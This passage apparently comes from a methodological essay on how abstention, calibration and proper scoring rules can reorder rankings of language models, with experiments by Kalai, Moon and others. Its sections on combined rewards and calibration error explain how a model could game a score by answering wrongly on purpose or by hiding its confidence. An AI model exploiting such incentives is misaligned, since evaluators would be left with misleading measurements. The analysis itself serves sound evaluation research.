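Comparing systems at one fixed coverage makes L irrelevant. If both systems answer 80 questions, the one with more right answers has fewer wrong ones, so it wins whatever the value of L. But the author can still choose the coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, reports risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, while *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific claims, reports it at 80% and 90%. If two systems' risk curves cross at 75%, one system wins at 70% and the other at 80%. Each system must also work down its own ranking of questions until it reaches the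 set coverage, however unsure it is by then, so the implied threshold again varies by system.

Another option is to fix the accuracy and compare coverage. A required accuracy of 80% is a good deal looser than an answer threshold of 80%, because accuracy is an average over all the answers. The invented system above can answer 50 questions at 80% accuracy even though it is only 70% sure on 30 of them, since its surer answers raise the average. Under the penalty of 4 in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, which does set an answer threshold of 80%, the same system should answer only 20. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, avoids depending on one target by reporting coverage over a range of them.

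Some operating points rule out a system however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, and the best put the right disease first in 4.6% of cases. If that model answers 10% of cases, its accuracy on them can't exceed 46%, even if they include every case it gets right. All eight models therefore fail a target of 50% accuracy at 10% coverage. At 5% coverage, the best model's ceiling would be 92%, so it could meet the same target.

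To avoid choosing a single coverage level, many researchers report the area under the whole risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. It averages the selective risk over every coverage from nearly zero to 100%. Weighting all these coverages is also a choice, because a user who needs 80% coverage has little interest in how a system does at 5%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that does best at coverages of 50% to 70% and gets a favourable area, although it does worse at 80%.

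The average also weights errors on sure answers much more heavily than errors on unsure ones. The surest answer is kept at every coverage level, so an error on it always counts, and it counts most at low coverage, where few other answers are kept. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the exact weights. With 1,000 answers, an error on the surest one weighs about 7.5, an error in the middle about 0.7 and an error on the least sure 0.001.

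*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) considers this a defect. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one method classified more images correctly and ranked its errors better than another, yet had the worse AURC. The cause was a handful of confident errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. The paper's replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of errors among the kept answers by the number of all cases instead of the number kept. An error's weight then falls linearly from the most confident answer to the least, so the most confident error counts twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking, instead of eleven times as much. Re-ranking 13 methods with AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

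A technical choice that few readers would notice can therefore reorder the leading methods. Whether AUGRC is the right fix depends on the use. Traub and colleagues require a score to improve whenever either accuracy or the ranking of errors improves while the other stays fixed. They measure that ranking with AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. Their formula implies that, at equal accuracy, AUGRC orders systems exactly as AUROC does. But someone who will act only on the surest 5% of answers has good reason to weigh confident errors heavily, so AURC may suit them better. Traub and colleagues keep fixed operating points for specific applications, and suggest using a partial area when some coverages don't matter.

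AURC is still widely used. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) derives the same kind of weights and treats them as a useful link to training methods. The value of AURC also depends on how it is calculated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of its coverage grid, and warns that pooling the five parts of its test data can give an appreciably different value from averaging their separate results.

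### The case for leaving the cost out

Authors have decent reasons to prefer a formula without a penalty. Hand and Christen, despite their criticism, report that users, including doctors and even people in finance, who can count in money, find it hard to put a number on the relative value of different errors. The F-score and c@1 run from 0 to 1 and equal plain accuracy for a system that answers everything, so readers can compare them with older results. A score of −83, which GPT-5 gets at L = 3, is harder to interpret. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, defends the F-score on the grounds that it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

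A formula with no adjustable number also prevents an author from tuning the score after seeing the results, provided that the author chose the formula beforehand. An author who chooses it afterwards can pick from at least the five formulas in the table, each of which has a respectable history.

The F-score still penalises errors, but the penalty is harder to dispute because the formula doesn't state it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* states its penalty of 4, so a reader who thinks that is too high can substitute 0.5 and recompute the ranking from the counts. To dispute F-scores of 0.51 and 0.44, a reader would first have to work out that the formula penalises an error by about 0.34 points for GPT-5 and 0.28 for Opus, and then ask why the two penalties differ.

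## Proper scoring rules and what a yes-or-no confidence loses

Every score so far starts from replies that someone has sorted into right, wrong and abstained, so each one depends on a threshold. A system could instead answer every question and state the probability that its answer is right, which would let each user apply their own threshold. The test's author could still tune the ranking, because there is more than one respectable formula for producing it from the stated probabilities.

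Forecasters hold such formulas to a standard called properness. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens (or the answer is right) and 0 if not, and a lower score is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, her expected score is:

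p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. So she does best by reporting p, which makes the rule strictly proper.

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and scores closer to zero are better. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). It rises with q until q equals p and then falls, so the log score is strictly proper too.

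Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose the author uses the gap between q and the outcome without squaring it. The expected gap is p + q(1 − 2p), which shrinks as q grows whenever p is above 0.5. A forecaster who is 70% sure therefore does best by saying 100%.

### Honest reports, different winners

Properness compares the reports that one forecaster could make. It doesn't settle how two forecasters should rank against each other.

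Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions and get nine right. Ana states 0.99 confidence in every answer, and Ben states 0.70. The last row gives the scores of someone who got the same nine right and stated 0.90.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 0.99 | 0.098 | −0.470 |
| Ben, 0.70 | 0.130 | −0.441 |
| Saying 0.90 | 0.090 | −0.325 |

Ana wins on the Brier score and Ben wins on the log score. The best constant report under both rules would have been 0.90, but the rules measure distance from it differently. Compared with that report, Ana's Brier score is 0.008 worse and Ben's is 0.040 worse. Ana's log score is 0.144 worse and Ben's is 0.116 worse, because her one error at 99% confidence carries a penalty of 4.6 points. If she had said 0.98, she would have won under both rules.

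Ana is overconfident and Ben is underconfident, so a reader might blame the reversal on bad calibration, meaning a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. But it can also happen to two perfectly calibrated systems. Take two invented systems that each get 72 of 100 questions right:

| | Surer answers | Less sure answers | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
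| System X | 20 at 100%, all right | 80 at 65%, 52 right | 0.182 | −0.518 |
| System Y | 80 at 80%, 64 right | 20 at 40%, 8 right | 0.176 | −0.535 |

Y has the better Brier score and X has the better log score. X can identify 20 answers that are certainly right, and Y can identify 20 that are probably wrong. Neither system misreports anything, and which information is more useful depends on what the user wants to do with it.

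Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, compared how individuals ranked on real forecasts under three popular rules, including the quadratic rule (the Brier score). The rankings were highly correlated, though some individuals moved many places. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, criticised the common conclusion that the choice of rule barely matters, because it usually rests on a small set of popular rules.

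Merkle and Steyvers studied ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events on a website. The correlation between their rankings by Brier score and by log score was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One forecaster, who had made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong, came third on the Brier score and last on the log score. Another came fourth on the Brier score and first on the log score. Two standard rules can therefore produce almost unrelated rankings of the same real forecasts. However, with 21 events, a single confident miss can move someone several places, so 0.15 is a poor guide to what would happen on a test of thousands of questions.

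Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, worked out when the choice is harmless. All proper rules agree on the better of two forecasters if three conditions hold:

- One forecaster has all the information that the other has.
- Both use correct models.
- Neither model contains any error from estimating its parameters on limited data.

If any of these fails, the ranking may depend on the rule. Patton gives the example of two forecasters who predict the same quantity and each use their own information perfectly. One sees a weak signal that is always informative, and the other sees a signal that matters only in a crisis, 5% of the time, but is then large. The crisis forecaster ranks higher under a rule that gives more weight to errors at low values, where the crises are, and lower under one that gives more weight to errors at high values.

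Patton's real-world example is US inflation, where the forecast is a number rather than a probability but the same logic applies. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat those from a survey of professional forecasters, which beat those from a survey of consumers. The order changed when he switched to rules that penalise misses in one direction more heavily, although the best report under those rules is still the forecaster's true expectation.

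Two language models from different companies would rarely meet Patton's conditions. They learned from different data, so neither has all of the other's information, and both estimate their own chances of being right with some error.

### Every proper rule is a mixture of thresholds

An author who chooses a proper rule for yes-or-no events is choosing how to weight a set of simpler scores, each of which uses a single threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) restates the result that every proper rule for such events is a weighted mixture of this kind, and traces it to work from 1966 and to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989).

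The single-threshold score assumes that someone acts on every answer whose stated probability is above t and ignores the rest. Acting on a wrong answer adds a loss of t, ignoring a right one adds a loss of 1 − t, and the other two outcomes add no loss. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that this score differs from the penalty score only in scale and in a term that depends on how many answers are right, not on which ones the system withholds.

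Giving every threshold the same weight, 2, produces the Brier score. A right answer with stated probability q goes unused at every threshold from q to 1, and integrating 2(1 − t) over that range gives its Brier penalty, (1 − q)². A wrong answer does harm at every threshold from 0 to q, and integrating 2t over that range gives its penalty, q².

The log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. It therefore suits people who care a great deal about the difference between 99% and 99.9%, and between 1% and 0.1%.

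Ana and Ben show how the weights decide a ranking:

| Threshold | What happens | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | The user acts on all their answers | Tie |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | The user acts on Ana's answers and ignores Ben's | Ana |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | The user acts on Ana's answers and ignores Ben's | Ben |
| Above 0.99 | The user ignores all their answers | Tie |

Ana's answers are right 90% of the time, so acting on them helps users who need less than 90% certainty and hurts those who need more. The Brier score weights every level of required certainty evenly, and Ana gains 0.040 over Ben for levels between 0.70 and 0.90 but loses 0.008 for levels above 0.90. Under the log score, she gains 0.116 and loses 0.144 over the same ranges. Choosing between the two rules means deciding how many users of each kind to assume.

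A result by Winkler, a decision theorist, is a respectable reason to treat the log score's weights as the default. Winkler separated two uses of a payoff rule, keeping an assessor honest and evaluating the assessor, and showed that only a logarithmic payoff is compatible with both. But a forecaster who once says 100% and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity, and no later success can raise the average. Merkle and Steyvers cite one researcher who considers this severity an advantage and another who considers it a drawback.

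### The Murphy diagram

An author who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the single-threshold score at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar charts for weather forecasts in the 1970s. Each forecaster has a curve showing their average loss at each threshold, and the area under it is half their Brier score. For yes-or-no events, a Murphy diagram is in effect the decision curve from medicine, turned upside down and rescaled.

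If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first does at least as well under every proper rule, because the weights can't be negative. This is the same dominance as before, applied to stated probabilities instead of fixed replies. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better at some thresholds, and a proper rule that puts enough weight on those thresholds ranks that forecaster first. To check dominance on real data, readers need only compare the curves at, and just below, each probability that either forecaster stated.

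Ehm and colleagues found a case of dominance when they compared two sets of probabilities that the US economy was in recession, for 186 quarters. A survey of professional forecasters had lower costs at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates. The lead was statistically clear only at low thresholds, which matter to people who would act on a small risk of recession. The professionals did better partly because they had news from within the quarter, which the model lacked.

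Dominance seems to be much rarer when many forecasters are compared. Ehm and colleagues also plotted the ten forecasters of Merkle and Steyvers, using artificial data that mimic the real forecasts. Only three of the 45 pairs showed dominance. In each of the other 42, an author could put either forecaster ahead by choosing a suitable strictly proper rule. Five of the ten forecasters had the lowest loss outright at some threshold, so an author free to choose the weights could have put any of those five first.

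Some of those crossings are surely noise, given only 21 events. Checking many thresholds also raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, develop tests for such comparisons and report that existing methods become unreliable as the number of settings grows.

### Lopsided weights

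The Brier and log scores treat the two outcomes symmetrically, but many users have good reason to weight them differently. The website's designers coded its events so that "yes" meant a change, such as a new conflict or the fall of a leader, and a government may care far more about missing a war than about a false alarm. Winkler proposed asymmetric proper rules for such cases in 1994.

Merkle and Steyvers used a family of rules in which the weight at threshold t is t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). Setting both α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. A larger α moves the weight towards high thresholds and a larger β towards low ones. With α = 9 and β = 3, most of the weight lies around 0.8, and the forecaster who ranked sixth of ten on the Brier score ranked first.

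Their larger comparison covered 624 people who had each forecast at least eight events. Under the Brier score, the average of everyone's forecasts beat 519 of them (83%), the usual "wisdom of crowds" effect. Merkle and Steyvers then searched many rules in the family for any that made the effect disappear. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, the average beat only 333 people (53%), and the margin of error included 50%.

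They attribute the change to the second rule's heavy penalty for giving a low probability to something that then happens. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it was penalised heavily when something did. Individuals predicted upheaval more often and so avoided some of the largest penalties.

Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend that rule. They say they found it by searching, and they point out that it barely distinguishes between forecasts from about 0.7 to 1. An author with a stake in the result could run the same search, report only the winning rule, and truthfully describe it as strictly proper. As Merkle and Steyvers note, proper rules encourage forecasters to be honest but put "much less constraint" on whoever chooses the rule.

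They suggest first setting the ratio α/(α + β), which represents how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. When this ratio was between 0.2 and 0.8, the exact rule made little further difference to their results. This is useful advice, but they checked only rules with α and β above zero. The log score has both at zero, so this finding doesn't cover the choice between Brier and log, which changed the ranking of the ten forecasters more than anything else in their table.

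Johnstone, Jose and Winkler took tailoring further in 2011 by building proper rules from a decision maker's own gains and losses. This is the right way to choose a rule for a bettor or a company with known stakes. But Merkle and Steyvers note that someone must declare those stakes, which is difficult or impossible when many people use the same forecasts for different purposes. A public test of a language model has this problem, so its author can choose the stakes as freely as a penalty.

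### Sure or unsure

Many tests record only whether the system says it is sure, or whether it answered, rather than a numerical confidence. With a single cut-off, the score depends only on which side of it the system's confidence falls. If the cut-off is 0.5, a system that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure both answer, and they get the same score for the same answer. The rule is still proper, because a system can't gain by reporting a confidence on the wrong side of the cut-off. But it isn't strictly proper, because any false report on the correct side scores as well as the true one.

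Moving the cut-off can change the winner, as Systems X and Y from the earlier table show. At each cut-off, suppose that both answer only when they are surer than that, and that the error penalty L matches the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Error penalty L | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 20 | 0 |

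Y leads at the middle cut-offs and X leads at the high ones, so an author who reports only one row also chooses which of them wins.

Readers who see only the replies, without the stated probabilities, can even choose the wrong system. Suppose X and Y take a 100-question test with a cut-off of 0.5. X answers everything, with 72 right and 28 wrong, while Y answers 80 questions, with 64 right and 16 wrong. A reader who needs 75% certainty re-scores those replies at L = 3 and gets −12 for X and 16 for Y. But with X's stated probabilities, the reader would have used only its 20 certain answers and scored 20, so X is the better system for that reader. Re-scoring a closed-rubric test at a new penalty, as in the earlier comparison of four models on SimpleQA, can lead to the same error because it gives no credit to a system that could have adapted to the new penalty.

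Asking "are you sure?" without saying how sure is also a problem. Of two systems with identical beliefs, one may answer yes at 60% confidence and the other only at 90%. The test will then rank them by how they interpret the word "sure".

If a system states probabilities, the test doesn't need to fix a cut-off, and a reader can draw the whole Murphy diagram. Some university courses already grade exams this way. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes multiple-choice exams on which students give a probability for every option and are marked by a strictly proper rule. Asking for probabilities still involves choices, such as how to phrase the request and how finely the system may grade its confidence, and a system may not have a usable probability to report. But if the author publishes the individual probabilities and outcomes, readers can correct for a bad choice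 of rule, which yes-or-no confidence alone doesn't let them do.

### Calibration error

Authors who collect probabilities often report a calibration error instead of a proper score. The common version sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A system with zero error appears to report its confidence honestly.

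Expected calibration error isn't a reliable measure, because a system can often lower it by withholding information about which answers are more likely to be right. System Y has 80 answers that are each 80% likely to be right and 20 that are each 40% likely. If it reports those probabilities, chance alone will usually leave some gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and the calibration error averages about 4.6 percentage points. If it reports 72% for everything, all the answers fall into one bin, where lucky and unlucky results partly cancel, and the average falls to about 3.3 points. The measure is not proper, because Y gets a better score when it stops distinguishing good answers from doubtful ones. The same change would worsen its expected Brier score from 0.176 to 0.202.

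Kalai and colleagues object to calibration error on other grounds. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, reports it alongside accuracy, and its authors describe it as loosely indicative of hallucination, the confident falsehoods that abstention is meant to reduce. Kalai and colleagues answer with two extreme cases:

- A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, although it hallucinates on every question.
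- A model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

The always-wrong model attaches a warning to every answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it would be better to withhold such answers, particularly from people who ignore low-confidence warnings.

Switching to the Brier score would deal with dishonest reporting but not with the always-wrong model. That model correctly predicts that every one of its answers will be wrong, so it gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and a perfect log score. A proper rule applied to a system's confidence in its own answers measures how well the system predicts whether they are correct, so a system can score well by giving wrong answers and predicting that they are wrong.

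### Adding correctness to the score

An obvious repair is to award points for being right as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models on a reward equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

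The model's expected score is highest when it states q = p, which makes that score p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Both of Kalai and colleagues' extreme models would score 0 on this scale, and a model that is always right and states q = 1 would score 1.

This depends on how much correctness counts. In the general form, the model earns λ points for a right answer and, whether right or wrong, loses points under some proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues prove that the model has no reason to prefer a worse answer only if, at every level of confidence, the penalty for being right exceeds the penalty for being wrong by at most λ. For the Brier score, the largest difference is 1, when the model says 0% and turns out to be right, so λ must be at least 1.

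A smaller λ can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. With λ = 0.5, an honest answer with probability p of being correct scores p² − 0.5p on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which scores 0.

With the log score, no λ is large enough to stop a model from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose, because the penalty for saying nearly 0% and being right has no limit. If λ is 1, the model gains by doing this whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. Raising λ shrinks this range but never eliminates it. So the log score is the wrong one to add to a reward for correctness, even though it has the better claim to be the default for ranking forecasters.

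Damani and colleagues tested the Brier version on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. The combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the combined reward lowered the calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, which still left the model's confidence well off. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

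The best method on the original questions still depends on the measure. The combined reward had the best Brier score and calibration error. A simpler method, which takes confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer, was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its calibration error was 0.36. Someone who could recalibrate its confidence scores afterwards might prefer it.

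The condition on λ sets only a minimum, so an author can choose any value from 1 upwards when ranking finished models. One rival in the study was the model trained on correctness alone, with a second model to estimate its confidence. This rival had 63.0% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.22, against 62.1% and 0.21 for the model trained on the combined reward. The two score the same to within rounding at λ = 1, but the rival scores higher at λ = 3. Each model still scores best at λ = 3 by stating its true confidence.

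## Experiments that tell models the scoring rule

In the comparisons so far, the questions did not state the scoring rule. An author can also include the rule in the question, which makes it an open-rubric test. A model can then adjust its replies to the rule, so the author's wording affects how many answers are right, wrong or missing, as well as how much each one counts.

### Four models that knew the penalty

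Kalai and colleagues compared closed-rubric and open-rubric tests in their *Nature* article, using four models and SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Their closed-rubric replies are the ones re-scored earlier. For the open rubric, they added a note to every question telling the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold. The note offered credit equal to that threshold for abstaining. The thresholds were 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to L = 1, 3 and 9. For L = 0, they wrote "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

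The table gives average points per question on the penalty scale. Moon quotes the scores for L = 3 and L = 9 from the article.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Open, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 1 | Open, L = 3 | Open, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
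| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At L = 1, Opus comes second on the closed rubric and last on the open one. Knowing the rule added 0.20 to Grok's score, 0.13 to GPT-5's, 0.07 to Opus's and 0.03 to Gemini's. A likely reason is that Grok and GPT-5 had answered almost everything, so they had many bad guesses they could replace with abstentions, while Opus had already abstained on about a third of the questions.

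The reversal between Opus and Grok is probably not due to chance. Assuming the models' answers are independent, Opus's closed-rubric lead of 0.05 is about 2.6 standard errors, and its open-rubric deficit of 0.08 is at least 3.7. The reversal between Opus and GPT-5 is much less certain, because Opus's closed-rubric lead is only about one standard error.

Gemini's results at L = 9 are more surprising. On the closed rubric it dominated the other three models, so no penalty could put it behind. On the open rubric it comes last at L = 9, at least five standard errors behind Opus, which comes first. This is possible because dominance holds only for a fixed set of replies. The scores imply that at L = 9 Gemini was still wrong on 17% to 25% of the questions and Opus on 11% to 20%, although both had been wrong on about 30% when they weren't told the penalty.

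Two smaller OpenAI models swap places without any change of penalty. The score in both rows is plain accuracy:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, closed rubric | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy, open rubric | 21.8% | 20.2% |

Kalai and colleagues found both differences statistically significant (P < 0.01). GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions when they said nothing about scoring, and on 1.5% when they told it never to abstain. The extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, so most users would have been better off with the abstentions. But they were enough to change which model ranked first, so an author who ranks by accuracy can put either model first by including or omitting a request to guess.

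### The case for stating the rule

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know which kind of test would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce false statements. They used the answer-twice consistency check described earlier. It lowered all four models' accuracy on the closed rubric but improved every score, including accuracy, on the open rubric. For example, GPT-5's open-rubric score at L = 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30, and Opus's rose from 0.14 to 0.17.

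The rubrics differ only at L = 0, since the check helped on both at L = 1 and above. But at L = 0 the procedure for the open rubric was also different, because the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The reason given in the paper is that a check that leads to abstention is pointless when the model is told never to abstain, which is reasonable. Still, a developer could pick the better of two answers on a closed rubric too, so the gain of one or two points at L = 0 can't be attributed to the open rubric alone.

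They also argue that the harm of an error depends on the situation, so a test that hides its penalty makes the model guess what the penalty is. Students know when they are sitting an exam and how the examiner marks wrong answers, and they guess more there than in ordinary life. A model that has only ever faced tests of accuracy is, they write, "always in exam mode". Of the ten popular evaluations they examined, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They therefore argue that adding a special test for hallucination would do little while the main tests keep rewarding guesses, and they propose adding a stated scoring rule to the main tests instead.

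They concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because users rarely state a confidence threshold or an error penalty when they ask, for example, for a historical date. For an author interested in that use, the relevant result is Opus's second place at L = 1 under closed rubrics. The open-rubric ranking is more relevant to a company that can write the stakes into its instructions. An author can defend either choice, and at L = 1 the choice moves Opus two places in a ranking of four.

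With an open rubric, an author cannot raise the penalty after seeing the replies unless they run the models again, because the new penalty would not match the one in the question. But the author also has to choose how to phrase the rule.

### One line about abstaining

Moon, an independent researcher, tested how much that phrasing matters. The main experiment used four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training. Moon gave them factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, with the rule as Kalai and colleagues had worded it. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

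At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although models should be more cautious at a higher threshold. When Moon stated no scoring rule, the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

Moon tried several other wordings on the same questions. All but one of them state a threshold of 75% or its equivalent:

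| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| The original rule, with a request for a reply of a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The original rule | 20% |
| A mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" below 75%, with 0.75 points for doing so | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you don't know, with no threshold | 55% |
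| The original rule, with the line about "I abstain" | 91% |

The wordings that state a threshold are equivalent instructions for a system that accurately estimates its chance of being right and maximizes its expected score. Yet these models' abstention rates ranged from 9% to 91% across those wordings. An author can therefore get a cautious-looking result by choosing the wording, without changing the penalty.

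The extra line both names the abstention reply and restricts the model to a short answer, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The effect probably comes from naming the reply, since asking for a short reply lowered abstention and giving permission to say "I don't know" raised it.

The line can also change which model wins. Moon ran eight other open models on the same 500 questions. This table shows four of them, with penalty scores at L = 3 worked out from Moon's figures:

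| Model | Score, original rule | Abstained | Score, with the line | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.33 | 36% | 0.01 | 98% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.07 | 67% | 0.14 | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.50 | 17% | 0.10 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.96 | 6% | 0.07 | 91% |

OLMo 2 32B falls from first to sixth of the eight models, and Qwen3-8B climbs from last to third. Many of the scores with the line are too close to rank with confidence, because several models answered so few questions. But the reversal between the two OLMo models is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. OLMo 2 led by 0.40 under the original rule, and OLMo 3.1 led by 0.13 with the line, about five standard errors. Both models had the same questions and were told the same penalty.

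### Does a model follow the threshold?

A high abstention rate might suggest that a model has understood the rule. Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above the threshold. Nobody can observe that probability directly, but compliance has two consequences that a tester can check, provided that stating a threshold doesn't itself change the model's beliefs:

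- The share of questions that the model answers can't rise as the threshold rises.
- If the model declines a question at one threshold, it can't answer the same question at a higher one.

Under the original wording, the models failed both tests on average. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Across five thresholds, the models also reversed themselves on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version of OLMo 3 did so on 40.1%. Some of these reversals could be noise, and the stated threshold might have altered what the models believed, so Moon doesn't treat their frequency as a failure rate.

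With the extra line, the models nearly passed the second test, but mostly because they declined almost every question. The released version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500. When Moon made it guess on those, it got 32% right. A model whose confidence was below 50% on every one of them would have behaved the same way, so its flat abstention rate doesn't prove that it ignored the threshold.

Moon therefore ran a separate test in which the models didn't have to estimate anything. He showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On Moon's scale, a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. This is strong evidence that small models don't apply a stated threshold reliably, though some of them partly relied on their own assessment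 of the answer instead of the supplied probability.

Two larger models were better at comparing two numbers, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But they did little to apply that comparison to their own answers. When they answered questions in the ordinary way, with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested were more responsive than Moon's, and in all but one case they abstained more as the threshold rose. Their negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 show that they were still overconfident. Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, so Moon's results may not carry over to the largest systems.

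### Who decides what counts as an abstention

Researchers still have to sort the models' replies, and Moon used two methods. In one, a language model classified each reply as an attempt to answer or not. In the other, a simple program searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure".

For one OLMo 3 model, Moon scored the same 1,000 replies both ways at a threshold of 75%. The language model's verdicts gave −0.234, and the program's gave −0.543. Of the gap of 0.309, the coding of abstentions accounts for 0.273. (The rest arises because the second score judges each answered question by the guess the model made when Moon told it never to abstain.)

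Most of the gap comes from 143 replies that the language model classed as abstentions and the program classed as answers. Only 18% of the model's guesses on those questions were right. At L = 3, counting the 143 replies as answers lowers the average score by about 0.33. Another 64 replies, which the two methods classed the other way round, reduce the gap by about 0.05.

The gap is between two scores for one model, so it doesn't by itself change a ranking. But the program misses a larger share of some models' abstentions than others', because models phrase them differently. The released OLMo 3 usually declares an abstention at the start of its reply, and the two methods put its abstention rate at 70% and 62%. SmolLM3 rarely does this, and the methods put its rate at 10% and 0.1%. With the program as grader, SmolLM3 would lose nearly all the benefit of abstaining.

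The language-model grader is the better of the two methods. Moon labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without knowing which model had written them, and used a separate Claude model as a second rater. The language-model grader agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of the replies, and the program on 83.8%. An author would have some excuse for using the program, because it is cheap to run and anyone can reproduce its results exactly. But readers would have to re-grade the replies to find out how much that choice had affected the scores.

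### Other ways to state the stakes

Several other experiments suggest that the size of the stated penalty matters less than how the author asks. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn 0, and an error would lose between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the trial. The questions were school mathematics problems and items from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty varied. On the harder tests, they kept answering most questions even at penalties where answering was worthwhile only if they were about 99% sure. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

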